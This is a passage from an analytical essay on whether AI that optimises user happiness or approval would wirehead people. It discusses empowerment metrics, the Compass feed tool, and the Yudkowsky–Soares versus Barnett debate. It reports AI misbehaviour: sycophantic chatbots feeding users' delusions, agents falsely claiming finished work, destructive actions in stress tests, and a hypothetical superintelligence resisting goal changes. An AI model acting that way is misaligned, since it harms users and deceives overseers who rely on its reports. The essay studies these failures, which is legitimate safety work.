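Another proposal is to reward a system for increasing people's power to bring about what they choose. This seems to avoid deciding what is good for them. The standard formal measure, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed in 2005, is

empowerment = max I(A; S)

Empowerment is the maximum mutual information, I, between the action a person takes, A, and the state of their world some time later, S. Mutual information measures how much the action reveals about the outcome, and the maximum is over all the ways the person might choose actions. If each of n actions reliably leads to a different outcome, empowerment is log₂ n bits, so four such actions give 2 bits and eight give 3. Empowerment is zero if nothing the person does makes a difference to the outcome.

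By this measure, Bostrom's bliss loop scores very badly, because someone with electrodes in their brain can no longer affect much. A chatbot that makes its user dependent would also score badly if the user lost skills or friends. The system could detect this without information about the user's goals.

But the formula counts options without regard to their worth. Eight nearly identical jobs give more bits than a choice between nursing and painting, unless someone decides to count the eight as one outcome. More options can also leave people worse off. In the example based on Anwar and colleagues' model, when a cat video was added to a science show, the user picked the cat video and got less of what they valued. An AI rewarded for providing options would have added it. Developers therefore still have to decide which differences between outcomes matter and how to treat temptation.

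### Letting users correct their own feeds

Users could make some of these decisions for themselves. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) built Compass, a browser extension that steers YouTube Shorts, a feed of short videos, towards what a person wants on reflection. At any time, users can name topics they want to see more of or avoid, and Compass also prompts them as they scroll. If someone watches several video game clips and then dislikes one, Compass may suggest avoiding video games. When it can't tell whether a video fits a preference, it asks the user and uses the answer to refine a written description of what they want.

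Compass then has to make YouTube's recommender, which it doesn't control, act on this description. It inserts and removes videos directly, and it also imitates a user who engages with the wanted topics, so that the recommender learns to supply more of them. The recommender's objective never changes. Because the recommender responds to behavior, Compass gives it behavior that matches the user's stated preferences.

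Barua and colleagues tested Compass on 15 people for ten days. Some used the full system, and the others used a version in which they had to state their preferences and start each feed adjustment on their own.

| | Compass | Version without prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to preferences per person | 11.5 | 0.14 |
| Share of feed that users wanted to see | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of watch time on wanted videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |

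Both groups could change their feeds, but the group without prompts almost never did. This supports the earlier caution that people who set no limits may have forgotten that they can. Wanted videos made up only a moderately larger share of watch time than of the feed, so people watched more of what they wanted mainly because Compass showed them more of it, and only partly because they chose better among the videos shown.

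In a study of Compass with 15 participants, users felt significantly more in control of their feeds. Their ratings of how purposefully they watched did not improve significantly, although some described browsing with more intention. The time they spent on topics they wanted to avoid did not fall significantly either, but a study this small could detect only large effects, so a modest reduction remains possible. Compass also suggests some of the preferences it then satisfies, so it has some influence over the standard users judge it by.

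Compass acts on knowledge from the individual user, whereas a constitution contains a company's view of users in general. Compass's knowledge is therefore a better guide to what the user endorses, but the user has to keep supplying it. YouTube's recommender keeps learning from everything people watch, including the videos they asked to avoid, so Compass has to keep correcting the feed.

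## Do these cases show that a more powerful AI would wirehead people it understands?

Users of Compass can't change what YouTube's recommender optimizes, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think AI companies have a similar problem with their own chatbots. In their view, a company can suppress one bad behavior after another without changing the drives that produce them. They illustrate this with the delusions that chatbots have encouraged in some users, which they treat as a warning about far more powerful AI.

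### The argument from chatbot-induced delusions

In their If Anyone Builds It essay on AI-induced psychosis, published in August 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares argue roughly as follows:

1. Chatbots affirm that driving people towards psychosis is wrong, and they can describe how to avoid it.
2. In some conversations they do it anyway, for instance by telling a user who is losing touch with reality that he is brilliant.
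3. They went on doing it for months after their developers, under public pressure, tried to stop them.
4. Understanding what is good therefore doesn't make a system do it, and developers can't reliably close the gap with present methods.
5. A much more powerful AI built with these methods would also pursue ends that it knows people don't want, with far worse results.

Yudkowsky and Soares use the chatbots' answers as evidence of knowledge, and a correct answer shows knowledge whether or not it is sincere. The first step is therefore consistent with their warning that an AI's claims to be friendly are poor evidence when training has taught it to make them.

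One objection to the second step is that the users might have become ill anyway. About 3% of people have a psychotic episode at some point, and ChatGPT had nearly 200 million daily users when the essay appeared. Yudkowsky and Soares answer with their comparison to John, who condemns flattering people on the verge of psychosis but flatters his own friends in that state. John's conduct would be bad even if all of those friends were already vulnerable, and nobody should give him great power, however many other people he helps. The argument therefore depends only on the chatbots' replies, which transcripts record, and not on a medical finding about what caused each delusion.

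The comparison also assumes that a chatbot's failure, like John's, would show up in other situations. We distrust John because a person who knows better and does harm anyway usually has a motive or weakness that will affect what he does elsewhere. Whether this holds for a chatbot depends on the cause of its failure, which Yudkowsky and Soares admit they can only guess at.

They expected companies to reduce the visible cases eventually, since current methods are good at suppressing symptoms and the delusions were damaging the companies' reputations. They then expected new problems to keep appearing as old ones were suppressed, because the cause would remain. They summarize that cause as "you don't get what you train for". Training leaves an AI with brittle proxies, meaning goals that match the intended one in familiar conditions but diverge from it elsewhere. They compare this to human evolution,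 which shaped people to pass on their genes, yet people invented birth control.

They say the last step is the least certain. Chatbots don't seem strategic about causing delusions. For example, ChatGPT did not try to get a hedge fund manager who was under its influence to pay vulnerable people to chat with it more. *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, another essay in the book's online supplement, adds that lessons from today's models may not carry over to superintelligence.

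### A fault in the objective

OpenAI first responded to the complaints of April 2025 by changing ChatGPT's system prompt. It replaced an instruction to match the user's vibe with one to be direct and avoid ungrounded flattery. But Yudkowsky and Soares cite an essay by Kaj Sotala showing that in July it was still easy to get chatbots to feed delusions.

This is weaker evidence of a failed effort than it seems, because OpenAI could have done more. It went back to an earlier version that was also sycophantic, to keep that version's other gains. Other developers' models also behaved very differently from one another when Tim Hua tested them with an AI playing users with delusions, according to a summary on neonvagabond.xyz. DeepSeek-v3 encouraged a user who wanted to jump off a peak to see if he could fly, while Kimi-K2 did not go along with the delusions at all.

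An essay on jasmi.news, signed Jasmine, blames OpenAI for GPT-4o's sycophancy. It calls sycophancy an alignment problem, "but not at the model level". OpenAI was able to make GPT-4o less obsequious and eventually did, but its safety interests conflicted with its product goals. The company's incentives support this reading. A leaked OpenAI strategy paper from January 2025 described "interactions with real people" as competition for ChatGPT, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

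A fault that lies with the company can still do harm. Jasmine borrows a story from the safety researcher Ajeya Cotra about an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion dollars and has to hire an adult to manage it. Some applicants are saints, some are schemers, and some are sycophants who will do whatever wins the child's approval now. If the child chooses the applicant who was nicest in the interview, a sycophant may get the job over a saint.

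Matthew Barnett has since joined Yudkowsky and Soares's critics on this point too. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reject the analogy with evolution. They argue that evolution can act only on the genome, which contains none of what an animal learns during its life, while gradient descent, the procedure that trains a neural network, adjusts every parameter directly. They conclude that "you do get what you train for" and compare training to upbringing, in which a person raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will predictably condemn it too.

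In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a reply on LessWrong, S.K. objects that upbringing often fails to instill a society's rules about sex, and points out that GPT-4o's flattery violated OpenAI's own Model Spec. Part of the disagreement is over words, since "what you train for" can mean the reward or the intention behind it. OpenAI got what it rewarded, a model that won approval, but not what it intended. Meta rewarded hearts and got misplaced goodbyes, which fits Yudkowsky and Soares's view better.

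If developers get what they reward, a powerful AI rewarded for people's happiness would produce Bostrom's bliss loop, and the remedy is to reward something else. If they don't, such an AI probably wouldn't maximize people's happiness. Yudkowsky and Soares speculate that ChatGPT may be pursuing a certain kind of user satisfaction, or perhaps an upbeat cadence in users' replies. A powerful AI that pursued upbeat replies might get more of them from machines that type cheerful messages than from people. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, if it succeeds, predicts a disaster, but not necessarily one in which AI wireheads people.

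### A failure to recognize the danger

ChatGPT may instead have failed to notice that its users were deluded. OpenAI described the problem this way in August 2025, writing that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* adds that parts of a model's safety training may degrade in long conversations. ChatGPT might mention a suicide hotline when a user first speaks of suicide, but break its own rules many messages later. Yudkowsky and Soares also allow that a chatbot six hours into a conversation may have trouble accessing what it knows.

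The explanation matters because greater intelligence should cure a failure of recognition, as Hibbard expected, but not a failure of motivation.

A later change to ChatGPT gives some support to the view that it had failed to recognize danger, rather than being indifferent to it. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that a separate model writes about warning signs in a user's earlier conversations. OpenAI reports that safe responses by GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm, and by 52% in cases of harm to others, when the signs were spread over several conversations. If ChatGPT had been indifferent to the danger, the notes should not have helped. However, OpenAI also trained the model to respond more carefully to such signs, which could account for some of the gain,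 and the work did not cover delusions.

*Lost in Delusion* (2026) compared how six models handled conversations with distressed users, some of whom were also deluded. The models detected distress equally well whether or not the user was deluded, but differed in whether they acted on it. The researchers think the models know how to respond but don't treat a delusion as a cue to do so. Proprietary models did far better than open ones, and size alone did not explain the difference, so the researchers suspect training data.

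This result doesn't fit either explanation well. The models noticed the distress, so a lack of awareness doesn't fully explain their behavior, but the missing cue doesn't show that they had a competing goal either. The researchers also suggest that the tendency to go along with a conversation can override signs of danger, which is closer to a failure of motivation.

*The Assistant Axis* points to a third possibility, that a model can easily slip out of the character it was trained to have. In simulated conversations, the three open models stayed close to their usual assistant persona during coding and writing tasks but drifted from it in therapy-like talk and philosophical discussions about AI. The user's latest message predicted how far a model was from that persona much better than it predicted the change since the previous reply, so the length of a conversation may matter less than what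 the user has just said. When the researchers kept the internal activity of two of the models within its normal range, harmful replies to prompts that assigned a dangerous role fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of ability.

Yudkowsky and Soares would accept most of this. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, they say that language models switch easily between personas and that the important question is what drives the machinery that picks the persona. But a model whose character depends so much on the latest message is not clearly pursuing any stable goal. Its failures are a reason not to trust it with power, but they are weak evidence about what a successor with stable goals would want.

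### Human failings or alien drives

Yudkowsky and Soares cite the sycophancy and the delusions, along with cases of blackmail, cheating and antisemitism, as signs that AIs have alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that people do all of these things, so the examples support the view that AIs have human drives. Joe Carlsmith likewise notes in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that models learn from a vast amount of human writing, which plausibly gives them human-like concepts of helpfulness and honesty early on.

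S.K. offers GPT-4o as a counterexample, since it developed a persona obsessed with spirals and had users post about it on Reddit. The persona research has some evidence for each side. Pushing models that had not yet been trained as assistants towards the assistant persona made them describe themselves more like therapists and consultants, which are human roles, but pushing finished chatbots far away from it often made them mystical and theatrical.

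People also have a gap between the values they profess and how they act. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten leading models and 55 people a questionnaire about their values and a set of everyday dilemmas taken from Reddit. The correlation between the values they professed and the values they acted on was 0.3 for the models and 0.4 for the people. These figures are too close, and the human sample too small, to show that models are worse than people at acting on their professed values.

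All ten models also made almost the same choices as one another, while some pairs of people made nearly opposite ones. A person with a flattering friend can usually find a blunter one. If every chatbot has the same weakness, a second opinion from another chatbot is less useful, although a second chatbot did help Allan Brooks.

Even if a more powerful AI had human drives, that would not be very reassuring. Some people flatter others for their own advantage, and such a person would be dangerous if they were vastly more intelligent than everyone else and could talk to millions of people at once.

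### What falling rates can show

Barnett and colleagues mainly cite developers' record so far as evidence that developers can close the gap. Companies released models, saw problems and patched them, and models became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Sycophancy also fell once OpenAI penalized it in training. But Yudkowsky and Soares had said they would not be surprised to see the delusions mostly solved, so they can accept falling rates without changing their minds. Barnett and colleagues call such a theory unfalsifiable.

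Falling rates can't settle whether training removes the cause or only hides the symptom, because a fall is likely either way. Suppose a fall is 95% likely if training removes the cause and 90% likely if it only hides the symptom. Observing a fall then multiplies the odds that training removes the cause by only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. An observation that is 60% likely if training removes the cause and 20% likely if it only hides the symptom would triple those odds.

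One such observation would be good behavior spreading beyond what developers trained. In an experiment known as emergent misalignment, researchers trained models to write flawed code, and the models also began declaring themselves Nazis. Yudkowsky and Soares call this result a positive update, "albeit a minor one", because if bad behavior spreads like that, good behavior might too. They discount it for superintelligence because a model's idea of goodness may be subtly wrong, for instance by giving too much weight to social consensus, and because a model can have a concept without being driven by it.

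A developer could test this by training a model only against agreeing with factual errors, then checking whether it also does less overpraising of users, encouraging dependence and exaggerating its own work. If all of these decreased, the training would have changed something they have in common. If only the trained behavior improved, that would suggest each one has to be trained away separately. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that praise and agreement have separate directions inside a model, which suggests that overpraising, at least, might not improve.

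In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt describes a similar gap in AI agents doing work that is hard to grade. They often left parts of large tasks undone and claimed to have finished, but admitted it immediately when asked if they had completed the full instructions. Greenblatt infers that the agents may have known at some level that the work was unfinished, though it isn't clear that they could access that knowledge while writing the report. He mainly blames training that rewards work for looking good when graders can't easily check it.

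Greenblatt also gave a 70% chance that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like his, and a 45% chance that it would almost disappear. But he thought it very likely to persist on tasks where even experts disagree about the result. Judging what a user would endorse on reflection is that kind of task. For example, a couple might disagree, even years later, about whether a chatbot's advice on their marriage was good.

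A decline in flattery would be evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares's view if it extended to behavior no developer had trained or measured, held when models didn't suspect a test, and showed up in what users said long afterwards. A lower rate on a company's own test is not enough. Their *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* argues that an AI that acts nice 95 percent of the time is not necessarily 95 percent nice.

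They could still reply that superintelligence will be too different for any of this to matter. But if so, neither good nor bad conduct in present systems is evidence about superintelligence. To be consistent, they could use the delusions only as a counterexample to the idea that understanding guarantees good conduct.

### Three claims about knowledge

Disputes about these cases often run together three claims that the evidence treats very differently.

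The cases count against the general prediction that an AI would not understand human values. Chatbots can explain what is wrong with flattery, and many could recognize an error that they went on to affirm. The evidence doesn't cover everything that matters for endorsement, since researchers have not tested whether a model can predict what a particular user will think of its advice months later. But present systems know enough that ignorance is a poor explanation for much of their flattery. Yudkowsky has also denied expecting a superintelligence to fail to understand human values.

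These cases are evidence against the claim that understanding human values is enough to make an AI act on them. One clear counterexample would refute that claim, and models that correct an error when asked neutrally but affirm it when a user believes it come close to providing one for simple facts. The evidence about values is less direct, but models of similar ability respond so differently to deluded users that ability can't be what determines their conduct. Hibbard and Loosemore relied on something like this claim. Barnett and colleagues don't, because if training determines conduct, understanding has no special power over it. They agree with Yudkowsky and Soares on this point, and the delusion cases don't count against their view.

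The two sides' real disagreement is over whether developers can train an AI so that its understanding sets its goals. Yudkowsky and Soares write that nobody has any idea how to make an AI robustly pursue a particular one of its own concepts. Developers have tried to do this by rewarding replies according to a model's judgment. These methods have reduced flattery without eliminating it, and some related gains have shrunk in later models. The cases therefore show that training can make a model's understanding affect its behavior, but not that this influence would survive much stronger optimization.

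Huang and colleagues found that models did up to 6.6% worse when told to hold a value themselves than when asked to select it. This is one small sign that acting on knowledge is harder for models than having it. The researchers interpret the gap as a reluctance to play roles, so it may have little to do with goals.

Carlsmith questions whether safety requires the third claim in such a demanding form. He argues that developers need an AI that follows instructions in safe ways, not one whose long-term goals they would be happy to see optimized extremely hard. This leaves more room for error, since an assistant that stops when told to doesn't need a perfect theory of happiness. Requiring safe instruction-following would rule out the machine Hibbard proposed, but a company could still instruct an obedient assistant to keep its users engaged.

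### More pressure, more means and better understanding

Understanding today's chatbots perfectly would not be enough to predict what a superintelligent happiness-maximizer would do. Chatbots and feeds optimize weakly, because training limits how far a chatbot moves from its starting point and a feed can only rearrange what people post. They act through text, pictures and video, and their users can close the app. A stronger system might not leave users that choice.

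An invented example shows how more power to act could change the outcome even if a system's knowledge and goals stayed the same. The system predicts how much pleasure an action would give a person and how strongly the person would disapprove of it on reflection. It scores each action by subtracting twice the disapproval from the pleasure, then picks the action with the highest score.

| Action | Pleasure | Disapproval | Score |
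|---|---|---|---|
| Honest help | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Flattery | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Electrodes in the pleasure centers | 100 | 10 | 80 |

A system that can only talk chooses honest help, and its developers would conclude that they had solved the problem. Once it can also implant electrodes, it does so, even though it predicts perfectly that the person will disapprove. Developers could prevent this by giving disapproval a weight of ten instead of two, but they could not have learned that they needed to from the chatbot's behavior.

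In the same example, better understanding would help if the developers forbade any action the person would disapprove of, however pleasant. That rule would exclude the electrodes, and a more intelligent system would be safer because it would be less likely to miss an objection. Hibbard's hope is reasonable for a system that treats disapproval as a veto, but it fails for one that merely weighs endorsement against pleasure. The veto would also have to depend on what the person would say before the system influenced them, since otherwise the system could satisfy the rule by changing the person.

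Some evidence suggests that more freedom to act widens the gap. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that it "widens sharply" when models work as autonomous agents. In stress tests, models that did well on tests of moral judgment sometimes acted destructively when they faced conflicting goals or social pressure. The stress tests used artificial situations designed to provoke failures, so they show that such failures can happen but don't measure how often.

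Barnett and colleagues expect people to have time to correct such problems. Yudkowsky and Soares believe developers will get only one try, because a superintelligence could resist changes to its goals. Barnett and colleagues answer that many stages lie between a powerless system and one that can take over the world. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but can't conquer humanity. They argue that AI will pass through similar stages, and that developers can observe and fix its faults along the way.

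Wireheading is a difficult case for the reply that gradual progress gives people time to notice problems, because a system that does it well removes the complaints that would prompt a correction. Users' complaints led OpenAI to withdraw a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025, but that August, complaints about the removal of GPT-4o led the company to bring it back. Gradual progress helps people notice a problem only if enough of them remain outside the system's influence, or if someone recorded beforehand what its users wanted.

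Competition is also an imperfect safeguard. It lets dissatisfied users leave, but it pushed OpenAI to set growth targets. A single superintelligence with no rivals wouldn't face that pressure, but its users couldn't switch to a competitor.

The largest difference is in who does the optimizing. At OpenAI, people chose to reward and release what users liked, so the GPT-4o episode is better evidence about what companies reward than about which goals an AI would choose for itself. That evidence is still relevant to more powerful systems as long as companies train them. A company that trained a capable personal agent on user approval would be making the same choice as OpenAI, but besides flattering its user, the agent could decide which messages the user saw, which friends to suggest meeting and which bad news to delay.
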